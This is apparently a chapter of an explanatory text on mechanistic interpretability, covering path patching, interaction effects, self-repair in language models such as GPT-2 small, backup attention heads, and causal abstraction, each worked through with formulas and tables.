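Wang and colleagues tested one link at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to claims about any set of routes. They rewrite the network so that each component has a separate copy for each of its readers, and continue back to the input. Every route then starts from its own copy of the input. The two-layer network becomes

Y = f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀

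and the researcher can feed the counterfactual input to any of the four copies. A claim names the routes that matter. Those routes receive the clean input and all the others receive the counterfactual one. If the claim is right, the output doesn't change. The score is

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unimportant routes patched) / (average change with all routes patched)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction, a mechanism that many language models use to repeat earlier text. If "Aunt Sally" has already appeared, "Sally" is likely to follow the next "Aunt". In the standard account, a previous-token head marks "Sally" as the token that followed "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", an induction head attends to the token with that mark and copies it. The researchers tested this account in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs.

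One part of the account is that earlier text affects the induction heads' keys only through the previous-token head. This is close to a shielding claim, and on its own it explained 53.3% of the two induction heads' effect on the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token). The matching claims about the values and queries explained 64.1% and 48.7%, and all three together explained 28.2%. Adding further routes, including ones through other first-layer heads, raised the score to 73.5%. One of the induction heads also made repeated words more likely whatever came before them, which the standard account doesn't cover.

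A claim about which routes matter can score highly even if it omits some that do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of an output decided by majority vote among several identical components. If the claim lists only a majority of them as important, patching all the others changes nothing and the claim scores 100%, although the others also contribute to the vote. Routes can also mask each other by cancelling out. If f0(x) is roughly −x, patching the direct route and the route through f0 together barely changes the output, although each matters alone.

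### Components that need two values

Statisticians had already studied effects along selected routes in people. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) choose which arrows in a causal graph may carry a change. Every other arrow carries the value it would have had without the change. The resulting change in the outcome is a *path-specific effect*, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that path patching computes a deterministic version of it.

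In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. The drug, the pneumonia and the antibiotics all affect survival. To study how AZT and antibiotics interact, we might ask what AZT would do to survival if patients got only the antibiotics they would have got without AZT. We would then have to give pneumonia two values, the one it has with AZT when working out its direct effect on survival, and the one it would have had without AZT when working out its effect on the prescription.

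Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*, because it has to pass on its changed value along one route and its original value along another. In general, it is any variable that the change reaches by an open route and that has both an open and a blocked route onward to the outcome. They prove that if a graph contains one, experiments cannot in general determine the path-specific effect. If the graph contains none, and no variables share hidden causes, experiments are enough.

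A version of the counterexample in their proof shows why. Take two populations, each with three equally common types of patient:

| Type | Population 1, without AZT → with AZT | Population 2, without AZT → with AZT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pneumonia → none | pneumonia → pneumonia |
| 2 | none → pneumonia | none → pneumonia |
| 3 | none → pneumonia | none → none |

In both populations, AZT raises the share with pneumonia from one third to two thirds, so a trial gives the same result in each. Suppose that only untreated pneumonia kills, and that doctors normally give antibiotics to exactly the patients who have pneumonia. If patients took AZT but received only the antibiotics they would have received without it, two thirds would die in population 1 and one third in population 2. To know which population we had, we would have to observe the same patient both with and without AZT.

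In a network, we can give one component different values along different routes. Wang and colleagues' procedure produces a recanting witness whenever an MLP lies between the sender and the receiver and also feeds other components. In run 3, the MLP computes its output from the sender's counterfactual output, and the receiver gets the result. In run 4, the same MLP computes its output from the sender's clean output, and the other components it feeds get that result. This is possible because the researcher can store a value from run 3 and use it in run 4.

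Blocking one route and leaving the others open puts the network in a state that no prompt would produce, because an MLP normally sends the same output to every component that reads from it. The receiving component also gets a mixture of clean and counterfactual signals that may not have occurred in training, and a nonlinear component can respond to such a mixture in an unusual way. The path-specific effect is still exact for the altered computation, but it doesn't predict what will happen if a developer edits the sending component in the ordinary way, because that edit will reach every component that reads from it.

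Choosing a counterfactual input close to the clean one makes the resulting activations less unusual. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which it completed with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the number in the input to head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, while substituting a different number lowered it only to 88.0%. The researchers suggest that the head helps to detect that the token is a number, which the substitution doesn't change.

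### Attribution graphs

Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects can be determined in linear systems even when a recanting witness is present. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make large parts of a language model linear, one prompt at a time, and draw the result as an *attribution graph*.

Ameisen and colleagues first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a separate network that imitates the model's MLPs using millions of *features*. Only a few features are active at any token, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a word or a topic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For the prompt under study, they then freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each token) and the factors by which normalisation divides the stream at their original values. They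 also add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the graph's activations match the model's exactly on that prompt.

A frozen attention head just multiplies what it moves by fixed numbers. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is therefore

effect(s → t) = (activation of s) × w(s → t)

where w(s → t) adds up all the routes from s to t through residual connections and frozen heads, without passing through any other feature. The total input to t is the sum of these effects over all its sources. Two features that both feed t therefore have no interaction effect on its input. The additivity stops there, because a feature is active only when its input passes a threshold. Effects that travel through several features in turn need not add up.

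One of the graphs shows Claude 3.5 Haiku computing 36 + 59. Some features track the last digits, and others track the rough size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by reversing the sign of features. Reversing the features for numbers ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more broadly by comparing how strongly one feature influences another in the graph with what happens to the second feature when they remove the first from the model. The rank correlation was 0.72. They then made matching changes in the model and in its linearised copy. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1), but the discrepancies grew much larger over further layers. The graph is therefore better evidence about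 short routes than about long ones. The individual case studies are also weaker tests than they may seem, because the researchers usually tried the intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

### Routes that the graphs leave out

Freezing the attention patterns removes every route by which a feature changes where a head attends. The route from the S-Inhibition heads into the Name Movers' queries is one of these. A graph with frozen attention could show the Name Movers copying "Mary", but not why they attended to "Mary" instead of "John". If the graph for another prompt shows no route from A to the output except through B, A may still affect the output without B by changing where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation experiments would not reveal this route, because they also froze the attention patterns.

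Induction is an example of the failure. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. The graphs also leave out effects through the normalisation factors. They omit features that are inactive on the prompt, even when the important step was switching them off. The error terms have no inputs, so a route traced back to one ends there.

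The transcoder can also change the routes. When the model repeats similar computations over many layers, a single feature that writes to all later layers can replace the whole chain. For a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven similar features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer, and the cross-layer version reduced it to features in layer 1. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, that the transcoder can replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same outputs. A chain in which B shields the output from A, because A acts only through B, could therefore appear in the graph as separate direct effects of A and B.

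Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restored part of what frozen attention hides. Before the head turns its scores into an attention pattern, each score is a product of a query and a key. If the residual stream at each of the two tokens is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ qᵢᵀ W kⱼ, summed over i and j

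where the qᵢ are features at the attending token, the kⱼ are features at the token it may attend to, and W contains the head's weights. There are further terms for biases and errors. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" seem to search for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles in particular. A feature at "Sally" marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle.

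They tested this by changing that feature at "Sally" only in the input that selected heads use to compute their keys. This is the same idea as path patching. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. This is probably because the other heads had been compensating. Their method is limited because effects through MLPs are no longer linear, and because a token's score doesn't fully explain the attention it receives, which also depends on the other tokens' scores.

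Later work often still freezes attention. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of attribution graphs, ignores effects through queries and keys, and *DifFRACT* (2026) treats attention as constant in graphs of an image generator. The research group OpenMOSS has instead added interpretable attention features to the graphs. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers these graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B.

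Another approach is to train the model to use fewer routes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a model further so that most of its attention connections had no effect, then froze individual attention components to measure how much of each effect between features passed through them. To account for 90% of the effect, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of attending and attended tokens.

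## Why does the answer depend on what the other components are doing?

When a researcher patches one attention head, the others keep processing the run's original prompt, and they influence how the patch changes the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this for head 9.9, one of the Name Movers that copy "Mary" into GPT-2 small's answer. Restoring the head's clean value in a run on the counterfactual prompt raised the correct name's lead by 2.58 logits. Replacing the clean value with the counterfactual one in a run on the clean prompt lowered the lead by only 0.29. Both experiments switched the head between the same two values, so the difference must come from the rest of the network.

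A test of shielding has the same dependence. The researcher fixes B and changes A, but every other component is free to respond.

### The interaction effect

B is the component under test, and its bypass is everything else that reaches the later layers. Patching B combines B's value from one prompt with the bypass's value from another, so two prompts allow four runs. The clean values of the bypass and B are r and b, and their counterfactual values are r′ and b′.

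| | B clean | B counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass clean | Y(r, b), the ordinary clean run | Y(r, b′), noising |
| Bypass counterfactual | Y(r′, b), denoising | Y(r′, b′), the ordinary counterfactual run |

Denoising compares the two runs in the lower row, which gives the pure indirect effect. Noising compares the two in the upper row, which gives the natural indirect effect:

PIE = Y(r′, b) − Y(r′, b′)

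NIE = Y(r, b) − Y(r, b′)

The interaction effect is the difference between them:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(r, b) − Y(r, b′) − Y(r′, b) + Y(r′, b′)

Noising therefore measures PIE + INT. If we add the natural direct effect, Y(r, b′) − Y(r′, b′), we get the whole effect of changing the prompt:

TE = PIE + NDE + INT

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the pure indirect effect is the path-specific effect through B with every bypass blocked. Most studies use noising, so most published scores for single components also include an interaction effect. For head 9.9, the interaction effect is 0.29 − 2.58, or about −2.28 when calculated from the unrounded values.

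In the gate example, Y = 3A(1 − B), and A and B are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual one. Here A is the bypass, so

INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0) = 0 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −3

The pure indirect effect is 0, the direct effect is 3, and the interaction is −3, so they sum to 0. For the drug that works only with an activated protein, Y = AB, the same three terms sum to +1.

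The four terms can also be grouped by column:

INT = [Y(r, b) − Y(r′, b)] − [Y(r, b′) − Y(r′, b′)]

The interaction is the direct effect with B held at its clean value, minus the direct effect with B held at its counterfactual value. If B shields the output from the bypass, both direct effects are zero, so the interaction is zero too. A nonzero interaction therefore refutes shielding, but an interaction of zero doesn't prove it, because the interaction is also zero when Y = A + B, where A has the same nonzero direct effect whatever value B takes.

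### When the interaction is small

Suppose B adds its output to the residual stream z, and the later layers compute the output Ψ(z) from it. Changing the prompt moves the stream by d_B through B and by d_R through the bypass. The four runs then sit at the corners of a parallelogram with sides d_B and d_R. If Ψ is a flat plane over this parallelogram, moving along d_B changes the output by the same amount from either starting corner, and noising and denoising agree. They can disagree only if Ψ curves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

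INT = d_Bᵀ H d_R

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ |d_B| × |d_R| × (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

In the gate example both changes have size 1 and the mixed second derivative of 3A(1 − B) is −3, which gives −3 again.

The interaction is zero if B or its bypass doesn't change between the prompts, or if their effects on the output add up, as they do when the later layers are linear over the relevant range. Otherwise it should grow with the distance between the activations. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched values of six heads in GPT-2 small from clean to counterfactual, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

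They also ranked the attention heads of several models by each of the two indirect effects and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the order is the same.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word, singular to plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
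| Gender bias | a gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32.

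A counterfactual close to the clean prompt is not always the best choice. With the names swapped, noising would leave all four of the circuit's Induction heads out of the top 26. The interaction is small partly because swapping the names changes less of what the network is doing.

Interactions are also often small in the networks that researchers use to check their methods. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 Tracr programs from a public benchmark, and in 99 of them the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a component and its bypass rarely feed into the same nonlinear step. Finding the right circuit in such a network therefore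 doesn't show that a method can handle interactions in a trained one.

### Heads that one measure misses

In GPT-2 small, the two measures miss different parts of the same circuit. The values are in logits, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in the counterfactual.

| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
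| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Head 9.6 has the second-largest pure indirect effect of all 144 heads but ranks 142nd by natural indirect effect. A researcher who used only noising would probably conclude that the head harms the task.

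Denoising misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Restoring head 5.5 in a run on the counterfactual prompt has almost no effect, probably because that prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". The head can signal where a repeated name was, but the Name Movers have neither name to copy. All nine of the circuit's Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads are in the top 26 by natural indirect effect, but only head 5.5 is by pure indirect effect, in 19th place.

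The pure indirect effect also varies so much across prompts that its standard deviation is larger than its mean for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads. A claim of shielding has to hold on every input in the stated set, so an average effect near zero is weak support for it.

### Patching two components together

The interaction effect shows that B's contribution depends on the rest of the network, but not on which part. To find out, a researcher can patch two components separately and then together. Let E(A) be the fall in the output when the researcher patches only A during a clean run, and E(A, B) the fall when the researcher patches both. The *cross-interaction* is

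X(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

Since E(A, B) − E(B) is the effect that A still has once B is patched,

remaining effect of A = E(A) + X(A, B)

If patching A has no further effect once B is patched, then E(A, B) = E(B), and the cross-interaction is exactly −E(A). We can therefore test a claim of shielding against the size of the cross-interaction as well as its sign.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it for each of the four S-Inhibition heads paired with each of the nine heads that supply them with information about the repeated name. All 36 cross-interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503. Head 8.6 had the strongest ones, and we can work out how much of each upstream head's effect remained once it was patched:

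| Upstream head | Effect alone | Cross-interaction with 8.6 | Remaining effect | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (Induction) | 1.082 | −0.503 | 0.579 | 46% |
| 6.9 (Induction) | 0.443 | −0.295 | 0.148 | 67% |
| 5.8 (Induction) | 0.106 | −0.087 | 0.019 | 82% |
| 4.11 (Previous Token) | 0.451 | −0.252 | 0.199 | 56% |
| 3.0 (Duplicate Token) | 0.544 | −0.167 | 0.377 | 31% |

So head 8.6 carries a good part of what these heads do, but doesn't shield the output from any of them, as we'd expect with three other S-Inhibition heads. Adding up an upstream head's cross-interactions with each of the four S-Inhibition heads doesn't reliably show whether the four together shield the output from it. For head 5.5 the sum is −1.013, close to the −1.082 that full shielding would need, but for head 5.8 it is −0.223, more than twice the head's whole effect. The sum leaves out the cross-interactions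 among triples and larger groups, which also contribute to the effect of patching a set. The circuit's 26 heads have 67,108,837 cross-interactions, including those between pairs. A direct test would patch all four S-Inhibition heads at once, with and without head 5.5.

Even a cross-interaction of exactly −E(A) would not prove shielding. In the drug and protein example, patching the drug, the protein or both always lowers the output by 1, so X = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which equals −E(A). But the drug has a direct effect of 1 whenever the protein is held at its active value. X only measures whether A has a direct effect when B has its counterfactual value. Testing for shielding also requires changing A while holding B at its clean value.

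The sign of an interaction can also mislead, because its meaning depends on whether the component helps or hurts. Both Negative Name Movers also depend on the S-Inhibition heads. For example, patching head 8.6 halves the effect of head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62. Their cross-interactions with the S-Inhibition heads are positive, unlike those of the 36 negative pairs, only because the Negative Name Movers' own effects are negative.

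A cross-interaction can also be large enough to reverse the effect of patching a group of components. Patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75 logits, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Patching the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched.

### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

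Head 9.9 has a small natural indirect effect because later components make up for most of its loss, which is called masking. Wang and colleagues noticed this in 2022, when silencing all three Name Movers barely lowered the correct name's lead. They searched for heads that now had a direct effect on the output and named the eight strongest the Backup Name Movers. They suspected that the backups were a result of dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network at each step.

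A year later, McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as a necessary cause of this compensation. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured each later layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer before and after. Often a later attention layer contributed more, which they called the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. At layer 23 of 32, they accounted for 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed.

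The 2023 work removed whole layers and used only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and used a million tokens of ordinary training text for several of their models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to that logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers of several model families, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

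Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. A head's output usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The network then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this amplification made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they warned against treating the figure as precise. Some of the rest came from a few MLP neurons that had been opposing the head and now opposed it less. These neurons differed between prompts. In one case, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

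Compensation of this kind can hide a direct path from one component to the output. Suppose that B copies A, a third component C equals −A, and Y = A + B + C. Changing A by 1 changes Y by 1. If we hold B fixed, changing A has no effect, so B shields the output from A by the definition used here. But A still affects the output directly, and the experiment doesn't show it because C cancels that contribution. If someone later edits C, the cancellation can fail, and a developer who monitors only B would miss A's direct effect.

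### Do the backup heads back anything up?

In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of each Backup Name Mover twice, once with the three Name Movers intact and once with all three patched. The descriptions in the table come from Wang and colleagues.

| Head | Behaviour on the clean prompt | Effect, Name Movers intact | Effect, Name Movers patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | like a Name Mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |
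| 10.1 | like a Name Mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | like a Name Mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | like a Name Mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | copies both names equally | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | copies both names equally | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | attends to the second "John", lowers its score | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 11.2 | favours the first "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Three of the four heads that resemble Name Movers hardly change when the Name Movers are removed. Head 10.2, which does not behave like a Name Mover on the clean prompt, rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 switches from hurting performance on the task to improving it. These two heads account for about four-fifths of the growth across all eight. So a head that does the same job as the Name Movers isn't necessarily a backup for them.

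All four Name-Mover-like heads have a negative interaction effect, but the cross-interactions show that for three of them this interaction must be with something other than the Name Movers as a group. For those three, the negative effect is therefore not evidence that they act as backups for that group.

Backup does occur, though. As a group, the eight backup heads mask the loss of the three Name Movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that when the researchers set the Name Movers to zero, the correct name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backup heads at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

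The same work gives a proof that measuring components one at a time in an intact network can miss a backup entirely. Let q be 1 while the main components are present and 0 after their removal, and let a backup with activation b contribute as follows:

Y = q + (1 − q)b

While q is 1, removing the backup changes nothing and the derivative of Y with respect to b is zero, just as for a component with no connection to the output. Once q is 0, the output depends entirely on b. The researchers therefore score each head by how much the effect of removing it grows after they remove the main components. A score of this kind ranked a true backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution method they applied to the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the Name Movers, also in the intact model,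 reached 93%. Four of the top eight heads by the new score were on the original list of backups. The score agreed much less with measured repair in a broader set of 12 tests, where the rank correlation averaged 0.12.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on at all. If a component is a dormant backup, its contribution should stay flat as the researcher weakens the main component, and then jump. When they weakened the key neurons in four true-or-false models, the contributions of 68 of the 81 later components they tested changed linearly instead. Of these, 52 were *counterweights*, which oppose the main neuron even in the untouched model and oppose it less as its signal fades. Lines fitted at three levels of weakening predicted the responses at levels in between fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads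 they could test fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, far less than Rushing and Nanda's results suggest, though the tasks and measures differ.

The perfectly dormant backup in the proof is an extreme case. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small already contributed 0.57 logits before anyone removed the Name Movers, which fits a response that is always active better than one that turns on only after the removal. But three of the ten heads didn't fit a line, and the main evidence for counterweights comes from one task, measured at a single token.

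A researcher testing for shielding can find a counterweight in the intact model, because it is already counteracting A, but has to remove part of the model to confirm that a component is a dormant backup.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies two long-standing problems from philosophy to interpretability. In an example of *overdetermination*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time reveals no cause. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. Mueller's examples of preemption in language models are the backup heads and the Hydra effect.

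Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the preempting component but not its backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, because with a perfect backup the ablation would leave the output unchanged and the researcher would miss both components.

Noising and denoising fail in opposite cases here. Let A₁ and A₂ each be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input. The table compares an output that needs only one of them to be 1 with an output that needs both to be 1.

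| | Noising A₁ alone | Noising both | Cross-interaction | Denoising A₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

This is why Mueller recommends both removing a component where it is active and adding its signal where it is not. To find causes that neither test reveals, Mueller suggests searching over sets of components, perhaps greedily, because there are too many combinations to try them all.

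Mueller also argues that dependence isn't transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. In the terms used here, the ducking masks the boulder's effect. So if A affects B and B affects the output, it doesn't follow that A affects the output, let alone that it does so only through B. According to Mueller, this inference is reliable when B is a bottleneck that all the information from A must pass through, but there is no reason to expect single neurons or attention heads to be bottlenecks. If that is right, small components that fully shield the output from others should be rare.

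In 2024, Mueller conceded that nobody had found true overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components with similar functions usually add up, so removing one still has a visible effect. Later evidence shows this partial redundancy. In the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing one early MLP layer from GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, and removing only the next layer lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, and the extra 0.216 beyond the sum of the separate effects is the layers' cross-interaction. Testing each layer alone therefore reveals an effect but understates what the two do together.

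Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should measure and report interaction effects, as epidemiologists do, rather than try to eliminate them. A large negative interaction indicates a component whose importance noising understates, such as head 9.9. A large positive interaction with a pure indirect effect near zero indicates a component that works only when others are active, such as head 5.5. They could interpret the interactions this way because GPT-2 small's heads fall into groups with distinct jobs, which Wang and colleagues had already worked out by hand. The same numbers would be much harder to interpret in a model where many components share each job.

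They also say that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to control for every interaction. Testing whether a named A shields a named B, or the reverse, takes far less computation, even when B is a large set. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the change in A's effect after B is removed already contains every interaction, of any order, between A and the members of B. The researcher needs two runs for each value at which B is held, one with A unchanged and one with A patched.

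## How does causal abstraction test shielding?

Causal abstraction tests a whole causal diagram, rather than one pair of components at a time like the tests so far. A researcher writes down a small causal model of how the network might solve a task, matches its variables to activations in the network, and checks whether the network and the small model respond in the same way to matching interventions. To claim that the output is shielded from A, the researcher leaves out the arrow from A to the output, which means that A can affect the output only through the variables it does point to.

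An introduction by the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The small model adds the first two to get an intermediate sum S, and then adds the third. On the input (1, 3, 5), S is 4 and the output is 9. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we run the small model on (1, 3, 5) but set S to 9, the output is 9 + 5 = 14. To test whether the network's third hidden neuron stands for S, we patch that neuron's value from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5). If the network outputs 14, that is some evidence that the neuron stands for S. Unlike in the patching experiments in earlier sections, the small model predicts exactly what the new output should be.

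### The definition

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition. An *alignment map* assigns each variable of the small model its own group of activations, along with a function that turns the group's values into values of the variable. It ignores any activations left over. Together, these functions translate a state of the network into a state of the small model, and we can call this translation τ. The map also translates interventions, since overwriting a group of activations corresponds to overwriting the variable it stands for. Write ω(i) for the translation of an intervention i. The small model is an abstraction of the network if

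τ(state of the network after i) = state of the small model after ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a translation. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and then applying it to the small model.

Ignoring an activation doesn't remove its effects. When the researcher drops a variable, whatever fed into it now points directly to whatever it fed. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, using three neurons:

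n₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

n₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

n₃ = x₁ + x₂

The output is half the sum of n₁, n₂ and n₃. If we ignore n₃, the output becomes ½(n₁ + n₂ + x₁ + x₂), so the small model needs arrows from x₁ and x₂ straight to the output. This matches our definition of shielding, in which an arrow from A to the output stands for every route that avoids B.

### Mediation as a chain

The simplest small model with a missing arrow is a chain, X → Z → Y, where X is the network's input, Z is a hidden vector and Y is the output. Geiger and colleagues show that if the network has this structure, Z completely mediates the effect of the input, meaning that the indirect effect through Z equals the total effect. When the input changes from x to x′, they define the two effects as

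total effect = Y(x′, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))

indirect effect = Y(x′, Z(x′)) − Y(x′, Z(x))

The formulas differ only in whether the last term contains x or x′. If X has no arrow to Y, that makes no difference.

The reverse doesn't follow from one change of input, because the indirect effect can equal the total effect even when A has a direct arrow to the output. This happens in the earlier gate, with B = A and Y = 3A(1 − B) + B, when A goes from 1 to 0. Only the opposite change reveals the direct arrow.

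In the version published in 2025, Geiger and colleagues state that the chain and complete mediation are equivalent. They now require complete mediation for any change of input, and they measure the indirect effect from the other starting point, as Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x)). If this equals the total effect for every x and x′, then Y(x, Z(x′)) = Y(x′, Z(x′)), so changing the input does not change Y while Z is held at any value that some input produces.

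The equivalence holds only over the values that Z takes naturally. Suppose X is always 0 or 1, Z copies X, and Y = Z + XZ(Z − 1). Mediation is complete for every pair of inputs, but if an intervention sets Z to 2, which no input produces, changing X changes the output by 2.

To test whether component B shields the output from component A, a researcher has to include both as variables in the small model and patch both. As in mediation analysis, changing the input doesn't test this.

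### A worked example

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task called *hierarchical equality*. The input is four shapes, each a pentagon, a triangle or a square. The answer is True if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and False otherwise. The small model first computes P, which is True if the first two shapes match, and Q, which is True if the last two match. It then outputs Y, which is True if P and Q are equal.

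```
x₁    x₂    x₃    x₄
  ↘  ↙        ↘  ↙
   P            Q
     ↘        ↙
          Y
```

The first two shapes have no arrow to Y, so according to this diagram P shields the output from them. Likewise, Q shields the output from the last two.

Geiger and colleagues then built a network by hand to match the diagram. It represents each shape by two numbers. Four neurons in its first hidden layer compare the first two shapes, and another four compare the last two. The neurons in a group are all zero when its two shapes match, and at least one is positive when they don't. The alignment map assigns the first group to P and the second to Q, and leaves out the later hidden layers.

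The map also needs a function that turns a group's neuron values into True or False. Geiger and colleagues infer it from the inputs. If an input produces certain values in the first group, those values translate to P's value on that input. If two inputs produced the same values but differed in P, the abstraction would fail. Values that no input produces have no translation, so no patch tests them.

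The table shows two patches. The clean input, which Geiger and colleagues call the base, is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). The first counterfactual input, or source, is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). The second source is (triangle, triangle, square, pentagon).

| Run | P | Q | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | True | False | False |
| First counterfactual input | False | True | False |
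| Clean input, with Q from the first counterfactual | True | True | True |
| Clean input, with P from the first counterfactual and Q from the second | False | False | True |

The third row shows a patch from a single source. On the clean input, two of the four neurons for Q are active, with values of 1.494 and 0.123. The patch sets all four to zero, and the network outputs True, although it outputs False on both original inputs.

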